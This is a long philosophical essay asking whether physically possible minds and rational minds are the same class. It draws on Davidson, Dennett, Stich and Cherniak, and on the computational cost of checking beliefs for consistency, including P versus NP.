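# Physically Possible Minds and Rational Minds: Whether They Are the Same Class, and What Follows for Artificial Agents

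## What is a physically possible mind, and what is a rational one?

A physically possible mind is one that some arrangement of matter could implement under the laws of nature, whether or not anyone could or would build it. A rational mind is one that meets some standard of good thinking or good choice, such as having beliefs that do not contradict one another. Philosophers, decision theorists and AI researchers make general claims about both classes. Some claims concern whether any argument could persuade every possible mind. Others concern motivation. For example, *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) states the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal (a goal pursued for its own sake and not as a means). A claim that holds for one class may fail for the other, and writers do not always make clear which class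 they mean.

An argument is in doubt if some rational mind would reject it, but not merely because some physically possible mind would. Take the argument that all copper conducts electricity, this wire is copper, and so this wire conducts electricity. Suppose a machine considers arguments and signals its assent by setting a transistor to +3 volts. *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, a 2008 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on Read the Sequences, imagines a near-copy of such a machine with an extra component that resets the transistor to −3 volts at the moment of assent. The altered machine breaks no law of physics, and it rejects the argument about the wire. Its rejection is no evidence against the argument, because the extra component would have reversed the machine's assent to any argument, good or bad. But if a mind could understand and accept both premises, reason without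 error, and still deny that the wire conducts, something would be wrong with the argument.

### Minds and the kinds of possibility

A mind can be defined as a physical system that takes in information, forms something like beliefs and goals, and acts on them. This is close to what AI researchers mean by an agent. *The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan 2018) describes an agent as a program or robot with sensory input and some form of action as output, the agent proper being the part in between that decides what to do. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026) describes this process more formally as a loop. The world is always in some state that the agent cannot see directly. The agent receives an observation with partial, noisy information about that state and updates its belief, which is a set of probabilities over the states the world might be in. It then picks an action by some rule, the action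 helps to change the state, and the loop repeats. Beliefs and goals affect the agent's behavior in different ways. A drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal, but a pizza drone is also dangerous if its map mislabels a highway as the customer's address.

The definition sets no clear lower limit on what counts as a mind. A thermostat registers the temperature and acts to change it, so one could loosely say that it wants the room warm. But if someone wires its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will keep running the air conditioner as the room gets colder. Levine uses the example to distinguish the thermostat from an agent that could keep succeeding through such changes, which would need some model of what causes what. The definition also doesn't require consciousness, and Shanahan is inclined to think that human-level intelligence doesn't either. Yampolskiy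 (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, uses a broader definition that equates all minds with software. This makes the collection of minds easy to treat mathematically, but a program does nothing until a physical device runs it, and that device is subject to the limits of physics.

The picture of minds as points in a large space goes back to the computer scientist Aaron Sloman's 1984 paper "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds", which Ball (2022) quotes at length in *The Book of Minds*. Sloman wanted researchers to stop looking for a single boundary between things with minds and things without, and to compare in detail what systems can and cannot do, from thermostats and engine governors through animals to people and computers. He thought the space had many separate divisions, and so was "not a continuum, nor is it a dichotomy". He returned to the proposal in later work, and in *An Alternative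 to Working on Machine Consciousness* he urged people who study consciousness not to study only adult human minds. Shanahan includes in the space the minds that evolved on Earth, extraterrestrial minds, minds that evolution could have produced but never did, and every kind of AI that people might build.

The size of the space of possible minds depends on what "possible" means. *The Epistemology of Modality* (Mallozzi, Vaidya and Wallner, 2007, revised 2021) gives the standard definitions. Something is logically possible if it is consistent with the laws of logic, and physically possible if it is consistent with the laws of nature. On the usual view, everything physically possible is also logically possible, but not the reverse. Many philosophers place metaphysical possibility between the two, while others identify it with one or the other, but the choice makes little difference when comparing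 possible minds with rational ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) gives everyday examples of different kinds of impossibility: there cannot be a married bachelor because of what the words mean, nothing can travel faster than light because of the laws of nature, and nobody can get from London to New York in under an hour only because nobody has yet built a fast enough plane.

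Applied to minds, this gives three classes, from widest to narrowest: logically possible, physically possible, and buildable. Logic excludes a mind that both has and lacks a certain belief at the same time and in the same sense. It allows a mind that believes two contradictory things, because the contradiction is in the mind's beliefs and not in a correct description of the mind, so an irrational mind is not automatically an impossible one. A mind whose parts exchanged signals faster than light would be logically possible, in a universe with other laws, but not physically possible in this one. Buildable minds are those that people could produce with methods they have or could develop. A mind spread across the galaxy, with signals taking thousands of years to travel between its parts, may break no law of nature and still be impossible for people to build.

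The narrowest class is the minds that people are likely to build. Someone could build a strong chess program that resigns every game it plays on a Tuesday, but nobody has much reason to. What gets built depends on the pressures on the builders. In *The space of minds* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy contrasts animal minds, which natural selection shaped for survival, with language models, which companies shape to imitate human text, earn rewards on set tasks and please users. "Likely" also differs in kind from the other three terms. A mind is either consistent with the laws of nature or it is not, but calling one sort of mind more likely than another, or speaking of "most minds", requires a measure over minds, which is a rule that assigns weight to different parts of the space.

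### Coherence in preferences and beliefs

"Rational" is at least as ambiguous as "possible", and we need to distinguish four standards. An agent is coherent when its beliefs and preferences fit together. Instrumental rationality is skill at choosing effective means to whatever ends the agent has. Substantive rationality is responding correctly to the reasons there are, which may include reasons to have some ends and not others. Ideal rationality is the full coherence of an agent that has unlimited time, memory and computing power and knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

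Philosophers often call coherence "structural rationality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of someone who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. Any one of these beliefs might be reasonable, but together they are inconsistent, and an observer can detect this without knowing anything about her or her evidence. That makes coherence the easiest of the four standards to state exactly, and economists and decision theorists have done so with a small set of terms.

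A preference ranks one option above another, as when a robot bartender prefers serving gin to serving rum. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2022), in *Abstract rationality*, list several conditions that theorists commonly place on preferences. Transitivity means that if the robot prefers gin to rum and rum to whisky, it also prefers gin to whisky. Completeness means that for any two options, the robot prefers one or is indifferent between them. If the robot prefers neither beer nor tea to the other, but does not regard them as equally good, its preferences are incomplete.

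A utility function is an assignment of numbers to outcomes that represents an agent's preferences. Suppose the robot's numbers are 10 for gin, 6 for rum and 0 for whisky. Faced with a choice between serving rum for certain and tossing a coin between gin and whisky, it compares 6 with the average of 10 and 0, which is 5, and serves the rum. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved when such numbers exist. Call a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each a lottery. In Levine's statement of the theorem, an agent's preferences among lotteries must satisfy four conditions: completeness, transitivity, continuity (no abrupt reversals when probabilities change slightly) and independence (mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking as it was). If they do, there is a function u such that the agent weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly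 when

Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω),

where the sums run over all outcomes ω, and L(ω) is the probability of ω under L. The function is unique except for its scale and zero point, so doubling all the robot's numbers or adding 3 to each would change none of its choices. An agent of this sort behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. It need not contain any such numbers, and the four conditions put no restriction on which outcomes come out on top.

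Probability theory is the usual test of whether beliefs are coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes both the laws of probability, which constrain how confident an agent may be in different things at once, and a rule for changing those degrees of confidence when evidence arrives. An agent that is 70% sure of rain and 40% sure of no rain breaks the laws of probability because the two figures add up to more than 100%. A prior is the set of probabilities an agent starts with before it sees the evidence, such as a 50% chance that a barrel holds 80% red balls and a 50% chance that it holds only 20%. To revise a prior by Bayes's rule, one multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability it gives to what was observed, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the barrel example, drawing one red ball raises the probability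 that the barrel is mostly red from 50% to 80%.

Bayes's rule leaves the choice of prior open, which limits what coherence can settle. In the Read the Sequences essay, two minds watch someone draw four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. One gives a probability of 5/7 to red on the next draw, the other 2/7, and both have followed Bayes's rule. The first mind's answer fits a prior that treats every proportion of red balls as equally likely. This prior gives Laplace's rule of succession, which adds 1 to the number of red balls seen and 2 to the number of draws, so the probability is (4 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 5/7. The second mind would reach 2/7 if, for example, it started with the same prior but as though it had already seen 1 red ball and 13 white ones, since (5 + 1)/(19 + 2) = 6/21. Yudkowsky grants that the prior behind 2/7 may be less reasonable, but the mind that holds it is internally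 consistent, so criticizing the prior requires a standard other than coherence. This also affects the argument about the wire, because the objection that some rational mind would reject an argument is much weaker if "rational" means only "coherent".

### How the standards come apart

The robot behind the bar can pass any one of these tests and fail another. Suppose it intends to serve a gin and tonic, believes that the nearest bottle contains gin, and so intends to pour from that bottle. These attitudes are coherent, but the bottle contains petrol. The robot makes this kind of mistake constantly because it assumes that whatever is nearest is what it needs, so it is very bad at achieving its ends. (The petrol example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), where a thirsty person makes the mistake once. A single error with a misleading bottle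 would not show a lack of skill.) A better robot identifies every bottle by smell and never serves the wrong drink, but it prefers lemon to lime, lime to olive, and olive to lemon as garnishes. These circular preferences make it incoherent, but it is still effective in this bar because the bar stocks only lemons and the preferences never affect what it does.

If the robot now has consistent preferences and a new final goal, to poison the guests, it can recognise the petrol, pour it and skilfully disguise the taste without any failure of coherence or instrumental rationality. Whether it fails the substantive standard depends on where reasons come from, which is disputed. The encyclopedia's example is a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows which button will do it. On a desire-based theory, which derives an agent's reasons from what the agent wants, he ought to press the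 button. On a value-based theory, his reasons depend on what is worth doing, so he presumably ought not to. Substantive rationality also covers belief, where it is less contentious. A robot that believed in astrology could be entirely consistent and still be ignoring the evidence.

Even a robot with good aims and good habits cannot be ideally rational. Suppose it knows every guest's allergies and every recipe, and these facts together imply that exactly one menu is safe for everybody. Working out which one would take until morning, so the robot serves only water instead. That may be the best it could have done. Theorists use the term "bounded rationality" for doing as well as possible with limited time, memory and computing power. An ideally rational agent would have known the menu at once. The computation required grows quickly with the size of the problem. An agent that chooses among 10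 actions at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ sequences of actions to compare. Levine considers the assumption of unlimited computation a serious drawback of the classical picture of agents as utility maximisers.

Not everyone accepts that coherence and substantive rationality are two standards. Way (2022), reviewing Alex Worsnip's *Fitting Things Together*, contrasts responding correctly to reasons with having attitudes that fit together. Some philosophers, including John Broome, use the word "rationality" only for coherence. Others think there is no real contrast, because if a person's evidence is part of her mind, then believing against it is one more way for the contents of her mind to conflict. Fogal and Worsnip defend the distinction in *Which Reasons?*, and an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on structural rationality favours their view. In the example, a baseball fan honestly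 overestimates how strongly her evidence supports a win for the Orioles. She believes more than her evidence warrants, but she does not realise this, and none of her beliefs conflict with each other.

Someone can also hold attitudes that the evidence permits individually but that are incoherent together. If the evidence permits a confidence of either 0.60 or 0.61 in a claim, and so of either 0.40 or 0.39 in its denial, then someone who picks 0.61 for the claim and 0.40 for the denial has two permissible attitudes that add up to 1.01 rather than 1. Those who want to reduce coherence to responding to reasons can reply, for example, that evidence never permits more than one answer. Still, the examples make a good case for keeping the two standards separate, at least until an argument shows that meeting one ensures meeting the other.

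Dietrich and colleagues express the dependence on a standard by treating a theory of rationality as the set of all combinations of attitudes that the theory counts as rational. Any list of conditions defines such a set, and adding a condition can only shrink the set or leave it unchanged. Their framework also covers something with no attitudes at all, such as a rock. It satisfies transitivity trivially because it has no preferences to put out of order, and it fails only conditions such as completeness that require some attitudes to be present. The comparison therefore has to be between possible minds and rational minds, not between possible minds and everything that breaks no rule.

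The two classes are the same only if every physically possible mind is rational and every rational mind is physically possible. The machine with the extra component seems to be a physically possible mind that is not rational, unless accepting the premises about the wire and refusing the conclusion means that it does not really have beliefs about the wire. The second claim is easy to refute if rationality requires only coherence, because one can describe a perfectly coherent mind whose parts signal faster than light. It is harder to say whether anything made of matter can fully meet a given standard of rationality. A physical agent can plainly keep a handful of preferences coherent, but ideal rationality requires it to believe every logical consequence of everything it believes.

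## Must something be rational to count as a mind at all?

A machine that accepts both premises about the copper wire but refuses the conclusion looks like an irrational mind. Some philosophers would reply that it has no beliefs about the wire, because nothing that reasons this way can believe the premises. The best-known arguments for tying belief to rationality come from Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. Both arguments start from how an observer works out what somebody thinks. They don't rely on facts about human brains, so either one, if sound, applies to every physically possible mind.

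### Two arguments that believers must be rational

Davidson asked how an interpreter could come to understand a speaker without already knowing anything about her language or beliefs. Suppose the speaker looks out at the rain and utters an unfamiliar sentence. She may be saying, correctly, that it is raining, or she may be saying that it is sunny and be mistaken. Her words fit both readings, and the interpreter can prefer the first only by presuming that she is right about most of what is in front of her. Philosophers call this presumption the principle of charity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides it into a principle of coherence, which concerns how the speaker's beliefs fit together, and a principle of correspondence, which concerns how they fit the world. Piers Rawling stresses that the name is misleading, because charity is normally optional, whereas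 interpretation is impossible without this presumption.

The argument from interpretation to rationality can be set out in five steps:

1. The only evidence about what a creature believes, wants and means is its behavior and its surroundings.
2. Any behavior fits any belief, if the interpreter may add enough strange desires and further mistakes.
3. So the evidence favors one interpretation over another only if the interpreter presumes that the creature is largely consistent and largely right about its surroundings.
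4. There is nothing more to having a belief than what an interpreter with all the evidence could find.
5. So any creature that has beliefs is largely consistent and largely right.

Most of this concerns how an interpreter finds out what a creature believes. It supports a conclusion about minds only if there is nothing more to a belief than an interpreter could find, which is open to doubt. A detective who can identify burglars only by their fingerprints should not conclude that all burglars leave them. According to *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, much of Davidson's philosophy starts from a view of the mind that his work on interpretation does not support, though the view may still be correct. Ernest Lepore and Kirk Ludwig, whose reading the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* mentions, also find many of his arguments unconvincing.

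It is also unclear how much rationality Davidson required. Cherniak's *Minimal Rationality* (1981) points out that Davidson sometimes asked only for "a large degree of rationality and consistency". Elsewhere, Davidson doubted that anything could clearly convince us that a man prefers a to b, b to c and c to a at the same time. On that stricter view, the robot bartender with circular preferences among garnishes has no real preferences among them.

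Dennett's argument concerns prediction. One can predict an alarm clock from the physics of its parts or, more easily, from what its designer built it to do. With a chess computer it is usually easier still to ask what a good player would do in its position. Dennett calls this way of predicting the intentional stance. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes it as a procedure: treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of those beliefs. In its strictest form, the argument runs:

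1. To have beliefs and desires is to be a system whose behavior the intentional stance predicts reliably and in detail.
2. The intentional stance attributes to a system the beliefs and desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will do what is rational given them.
3. If a system is not rational, these predictions fail.
4. So a system that is not rational has no beliefs or desires.

Dennett's test for being a believer is generous. He applies the intentional stance to thermostats and to clams, predicting that a clam that believes there is danger will keep its shell closed until it is convinced the danger has passed. In his account, an observer starts by assuming that people believe everything their beliefs imply, then lowers this standard as circumstances require. Because the observer can lower the standard, successful prediction shows only that the system departs from the ideal in ways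 the observer can allow for, not that the system is rational.

Elsewhere Dennett denied that a person with contradictory beliefs could be described coherently. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, calls this the hard line and the more relaxed view the soft line. Only the hard line would make irrational minds impossible, but Stich finds hints of both in Dennett's work, often within a single paper.

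### What people do with four cards

Human beings are the least controversial examples of minds, so any requirement for having a mind has to let them in. Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, describes a classic test of their reasoning, the selection task of the psychologists Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird. Subjects see four cards, each with a mask over one half:

- Card A shows a circle on the left.
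- Card B shows no circle on the left.
- Card C shows a circle on the right.
- Card D shows no circle on the right.

Subjects have to name the cards whose hidden halves they must see to tell whether every one of these cards with a circle on the left also has one on the right. The answer is A and D, because a card breaks the rule only if it has a circle on the left and none on the right. In one group of 128 university students, 5 got it right. Most of the others chose A and C, or A alone. When the experimenters unmasked A and D and revealed a circle under each, many subjects agreed that card D broke the rule but still insisted that they had needed to see only card A.

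The topic of the rule makes a large difference. In another version, subjects had to decide which envelopes to turn over to check the rule that a sealed envelope has a five-penny stamp. The logic is the same, but 22 out of 24 subjects answered correctly. So people can apply this logic to a familiar kind of rule and still fail to apply it to a rule about circles.

Psychologists have found similar failures with probability. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people personality profiles and asked how likely the person described was to belong to various groups. If the person sounded like a Republican but not much like a lawyer, people rated "Republican lawyer" as more likely than "lawyer", which cannot be right, since every Republican lawyer is a lawyer.

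Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what such errors show. The pessimistic conclusion is that people's underlying ability to reason is defective. Samuels, Stich and Tremoulet's *Rethinking Rationality* discusses this conclusion under the heading of "bleak implications". The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that no experiment could show that the ability is defective. He held that the evidence for any theory of good reasoning is people's intuitions about particular inferences, and that a psychological theory of their underlying ability idealizes the same intuitions in the same way, so the two theories must agree. In his view, errors are lapses in performance, like slips of the tongue by someone who knows the grammar of her language.

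Stich replies that people may differ in their underlying ability to reason, as they do in the languages they speak, and that Cohen does not explain whose ability sets the standard. If each person's own ability sets it, a foolish inference is correct for anyone whose habits produce it. If the majority's does, a mistake becomes correct once most people make it. Sosa and Galloway (2000) think, in *Man the rational animal?*, that the exact content of the experimental results casts doubt on the philosophical conclusions that some have drawn from them. For example, in the experiment with the lawyers, one group judged the single categories and another judged the combined ones, so the result does not show that any individual held both judgments at once.

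Both sides can accept that the subjects have beliefs. Cohen accepts that people make many kinds of mistakes in reasoning. Stich observes that the students with the cards understood the task and defended their wrong answers with some vigor. It is much more plausible that they had mistaken beliefs about which cards mattered than that they had no beliefs about the cards at all, and if they had mistaken beliefs, the hard line is false.

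Dennett had another reason to expect evolved creatures to be close to rational. True beliefs help an animal survive, so natural selection should favor good ways of forming them. Stich answers with experiments on rats. The psychologist John Garcia and his colleagues gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavor and then a dose of radiation that made them ill. After a single episode the rats avoided that flavor, and other laboratories found the same effect when the radiation came as much as 12 hours after the meal. Stich suspects that most illness in wild rats has nothing to do with distinctive food. If so, a rat that treats the last novel flavor as poison will usually be wrong, but natural selection could still favor the habit, because eating poison does more harm than missing a meal. An argument from natural selection also could not cover minds that did not evolve.

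### Similar to us, or rational?

Extreme irrationality makes it hard to say what someone believes. Stich explains this without appealing to a standard of rationality. On his account, when we say someone believes that the shop is closed, we attribute to him an inner state similar to the one that would lead us to sincerely say "the shop is closed." The similarity depends partly on what else the state would lead him to infer. If his inferences are too different from ours, none of our sentences describes his state well.

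Two of Stich's examples show how this works. A boy at a lemonade stand hands over two cents too little in change. His customer supposes that he is not yet very good at sums, rather than that he believes a quarter is worth 23 cents or has no beliefs about money. Otto's job is to order an evacuation if a red light flashes, but when it flashes he does nothing. He later explains that he knew the instruction by heart, was alert and noticed the light, but that evacuating the building did not occur to him. Nobody would accept this, and an inquiry would look for a hidden motive. Both failures fall short of ideal rationality, but most of us can imagine making the boy's mistake and not Otto's.

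Stich's account fits such cases better than the hard line does. An ideally rational agent would draw every conclusion that follows from its beliefs, so it would reason very differently from us. By Stich's test of similarity, it might be as hard to describe as an insane person. Difficulty in interpreting a strange mind is therefore poor evidence that the mind is irrational.

But the account explains when people are comfortable attributing beliefs better than it explains which physical systems have minds. An alien could have inner states that reliably guided its actions even if no human sentence accurately described them. Whether a mind needs any rationality depends on what beliefs and desires must do in whatever has them.

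### Minimal rationality

Cherniak uses a Sherlock Holmes story to argue that having beliefs requires some rationality, but not ideal rationality. Holmes wants to know where an opponent has hidden a photograph, so he has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire", and he watches as the opponent runs to save the picture. Holmes can predict this because he knows what the opponent wants and believes. If having beliefs required no rationality, someone who wanted to save the photograph and believed it was about to burn would be no more likely to fetch it than to do anything else. If it required ideal rationality, the opponent, who is sometimes forgetful and careless, would have no beliefs for Holmes to use. Cherniak rejects both options because people make such predictions successfully every day.

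His basic condition is that an agent must attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that would tend to satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true. It must also not attempt too many actions that wouldn't. Otherwise, a creature that moved at random would eventually count as having any beliefs we chose to attribute to it.

An agent that acts on its beliefs must reason from them. Suppose someone below a dam believes that the dam will break if it rains, and that it is raining, and she doesn't want to drown. If she could never draw useful conclusions, such as that the dam will break, she could not act on her beliefs, and there would be no point in attributing them to her. Cherniak therefore requires an agent to remove some of the contradictions that arise among its beliefs and to make some of the sound inferences that appear useful to it, though not necessarily all of them. His example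 is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. In 1981 many mathematicians had long wanted to know whether the conjecture followed from the axioms they accepted, but their failure to find out was no reason to deny that they accepted those axioms.

This requirement is even weaker than bounded rationality. Cherniak thinks people ought to make all the inferences that are feasible for them and apparently useful. But someone who overlooks an easy and useful step in a proof has only made a mistake, and still believes the premises. Trying to make every sound inference would itself be irrational, since most are useless and deriving them would leave no time for anything else.

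### Why contradictory beliefs can sit side by side

*Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* (Cherniak, 1983) uses the psychology of memory to explain how someone can miss an obvious conclusion. In the model it adopts, short-term memory holds about six items, for less than half a minute unless the person keeps repeating them. Long-term memory has no practical limit, but what it holds is almost inert. A person can draw a conclusion from two beliefs, or notice that they conflict, only when both are in short-term memory.

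Jones, for instance, proves at one stage of a long derivation that a = b and at another that b = c. Later he wonders whether a = c and cannot work it out. He still believes both equations, and would say so if asked, but he isn't thinking of them at the same time. If he had both clearly in mind and still could not see that a = c, we would begin to doubt that he understood them. Cherniak therefore applies a stricter standard of rationality to the beliefs a person is using than to those stored in memory.

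The organization of long-term memory produces more dangerous lapses. To check whether a gasoline tank is empty, Smith looks inside while holding a lit match nearby. He knows that flames ignite gasoline and that his match has a flame, and he does not want to die. According to Cherniak, Smith has in effect filed the match under sources of light and the danger under ways of starting fires, and at that moment he is looking for light. Scientists make the same kind of error. At least a decade before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that molds cause clear spots in cultures of bacteria, and that a clear spot means the bacteria are not growing. But they thought of the molds as a laboratory nuisance and did not consider that molds might release something that stops bacteria.

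The simpler explanation is that Smith believed in the danger throughout but failed to recall it. Someone committed to ideal rationality could say instead that Smith stopped believing in it for a moment. But people act on a belief, forget it and act on it again all the time, so on this account they would be changing their minds constantly. Similarly, a person who never compares all three options at once can have cyclic preferences, which gives an answer to Davidson's doubt about the man who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a.

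Dividing memory into compartments has benefits as well as drawbacks. Searching everything one knows before each decision would take too long, and searching at random would rarely turn up anything useful. It is faster to store related items together and search only the part that seems relevant, but conflicts between different parts then tend to go unnoticed. In Cherniak's words, "Global rationality requires some local irrationality." However, a memory in too many isolated pieces would no longer amount to a single system of beliefs. The details come from human psychology, and Cherniak allows that other kinds of agents might not have a memory like this. But the human case is enough to show that a mind can hold contradictory beliefs.

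### Where the floor lies

Dennett objected that any standard of rationality below perfection would be arbitrary. He compared it to a chess rule that counts a game as legal as long as it contains no more than some fixed number of illegal moves. Cherniak replied that the standard depends on which inferences are easy or hard for a particular kind of creature, which psychologists can investigate. He accepted that the boundary is vague, and left open whether there are any inferences that every believer must be able to make.

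Hoek, in *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, shows how hard it is to define minimal rationality more exactly. One might require a minimally rational agent to believe every direct consequence of its beliefs. But if every easy step counts as direct, a chain of them can lead to a very remote conclusion, and the agent would have to be ideally rational. Hoek avoids this by counting only steps that take no effort, such as going from "tigers and zebras are striped" to "tigers are striped", since any number of these together still takes no effort. This requirement allows for ordinary ignorance, whereas an ideally rational person would never need a calculator and would know how to solve a Rubik's cube on seeing it.

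On Cherniak's view, whether the machine with the extra component has beliefs about the copper wire depends on what else it does. If it always signals dissent but still picks out the wire when it needs a conductor, its beliefs are guiding its actions and only its signals are wrong. If the component stops all of the machine's conclusions from affecting what it does, there is no reason to attribute beliefs to the machine. A machine that blocked only arguments about copper, and reasoned normally about everything else, would probably count as a mind, so a physically possible mind may reject a good argument.

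### Refusing the word "mind"

If the word "mind" applied only to ideally rational systems, it would exclude every human being, including the students with the cards. Every mind would then be rational by definition, so no experiment could find an irrational one. Cherniak calls accepting the ideal conditions "a sulk because of human finitude", since it means giving up on predicting people from what they believe and want.

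The strict definition would also change nothing about the systems it excluded. Suppose the robot bartender that wants to poison its guests has contradictory beliefs about the guest list and circular preferences among garnishes. It would not count as a mind, but it would still pick out the petrol, disguise the taste and serve the drink, and anyone who wanted to stop it would still have to predict what it would do next. Similarly, a program that diagnosed illnesses well but contradicted itself about geography would be just as useful to a hospital even if it did not count as a mind.

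There is more reason to withhold the word "mind" from a system that falls below Cherniak's floor, because attributing beliefs and desires to it would not help anyone predict it. It could still be dangerous, like a runaway truck, and people would have to predict it from its design or its physics. But the arguments from interpretation and prediction support only this floor. If "every mind is rational" means only that every mind is above the floor, then Smith counts as rational even while he holds his match to the gasoline tank.

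## Can any physical system be ideally rational?

Every physical system has limited time, memory and computing power, so by definition nothing made of matter is ideally rational. It is less obvious whether a limited system could still reach the same beliefs and choices as an ideal agent. A pocket calculator has very little memory, yet it gives the same answer to 7 × 8 as an unlimited mind would. *Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government* (Doyle, 1987) describes the ideal agent that a system would have to match. At every instant, this agent considers all its possible actions, judges how likely and how desirable each consequence is, and picks an action with the highest expected utility.

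An ideally rational agent grasps every consequence of its beliefs, a property philosophers call logical omniscience. Ya Libnan's *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026) reports that on November 20, 2026, an Anthropic mathematician released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's AI. The hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, had been unproved since 1859. A logically omniscient agent that accepted the usual axioms of mathematics would have been certain of it all along.

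### The cost of checking for contradictions

Logical omniscience includes noticing every contradiction among one's own beliefs. Suppose the robot bartender believes the following: the gin or the rum is in the cellar; if the gin is in the cellar, the cellar is locked; the cellar is not locked; and the rum is not in the cellar. Any three of these beliefs are consistent, but all four together are not. We can check this with a truth table, which has one line for each combination of true and false among the basic propositions. Here there are three (the gin is in the cellar, the rum is in the cellar, the cellar is locked), so the table has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 lines. The beliefs are consistent if at least one line makes them all true, and here none does. Each further independent proposition doubles the table, so n propositions need 2ⁿ lines.

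Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, calculated how large a truth table an extremely fast computer could check. His imaginary machine checks one line in the time light takes to cross a proton, or about 2.9 × 10²³ lines per second. Over 20 billion years, somewhat longer than the universe has existed, it would check just under 2 × 10⁴¹ lines. That is enough to finish a table for 137 propositions but not one for 138, which has 2¹³⁸ lines, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹.

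Better hardware barely raises this limit. A machine a thousand times faster could handle 147 propositions instead of 137. Turning each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ protons in the observable universe into a copy of the original machine would raise the limit to 402. A quantum computer running Grover's algorithm, a general search method, would need only about the square root of the number of steps, which would roughly double the number of propositions it could handle. Cherniak estimates that an adult's mind holds around 3 million items, including 100,000 pieces of general knowledge and 2 million memories of particular events. The number of lines in a truth table for 100,000 independent propositions has 30,103 digits.

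Cherniak was arguing against the strictest version of the principle of charity, which requires an interpreter to treat a speaker as perfectly consistent. No speaker could achieve that consistency by checking truth tables. But nobody would check the robot's beliefs about the cellar that way, because it is quicker to start from the definite facts. The rum is not in the cellar, so the gin must be, and so the cellar must be locked, which contradicts the belief that it is not locked. Computer programs called SAT solvers work similarly. They assume that one proposition is true or false, deduce what they can, back up when they reach a contradiction, and record its cause so as not to repeat it. These programs can often deal quickly with far more than 138 propositions, although some sets of propositions still take them exponentially long. The calculation therefore rules out using truth tables to check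 a speaker's consistency, but it does not show that the check is impossible by other methods.

### What depends on P ≠ NP

Whether any method can check beliefs for consistency quickly in every case depends on whether P = NP, the best-known open question in computer science. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A completed Sudoku grid, for example, is easy to check even if it was hard to find. Checking beliefs for consistency is in NP because a computer can easily confirm that a given line of the table makes them all true. It is also among the hardest problems in NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time method for it would yield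 one for every other problem in the class. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no method of checking consistency is fast in every case.

By late November 2026, nobody had proved that P ≠ NP. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was 96% confident that it was true. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) explains that he lowered his confidence from 97% to 95% when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a related conjecture in October. He then raised it to 96% when both companies proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue that researchers had long regarded as a warm-up for P ≠ NP.

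The conjecture that fell in October bears directly on the cost of consistency. The exponential time hypothesis held that any method for a standard version of the problem, in which each condition involves three propositions, needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed c greater than 0. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's new algorithm. Apart from a polynomial factor, it is

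2^O(n log log n / √(log n)),

where O hides a constant multiplier. For large enough n, this is smaller than 2ᶜⁿ for any c, however small, but it is still larger than any polynomial. The improvement also arrives very late. If the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, then at n = 65,536 the exponent is simply n, which is no better than a truth table. It does not fall to half of n until n reaches 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the best existing SAT solvers in practice.

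One common reason for believing that P ≠ NP is that many clever people have looked for a fast method and failed. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a two-year-old draft that gave this reason for P ≠ NP and for two narrower conjectures, about finding three numbers that add up to zero and about finding shortest paths. Both narrower conjectures have since turned out to be false, which weakens this reason for believing that P ≠ NP. The draft also gave a second reason, which applies only to P ≠ NP, that a fast method for checking consistency would make every problem in NP easy, and this would be much more surprising.

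Even a proof that P = NP might not help a physical mind much. A method that took n¹⁰⁰ steps would run in polynomial time, but for 138 propositions it would need about 10²¹⁴ steps, far more than checking the whole truth table. Nor would a proof that P ≠ NP show that any particular mind's beliefs are hard to check, since it concerns the worst cases as problems grow. Checking consistency is a serious obstacle for a mind with many interlocking beliefs, but how hard it is depends on which beliefs they are and on whether P ≠ NP, which is unproved.

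### Questions that no computer can answer

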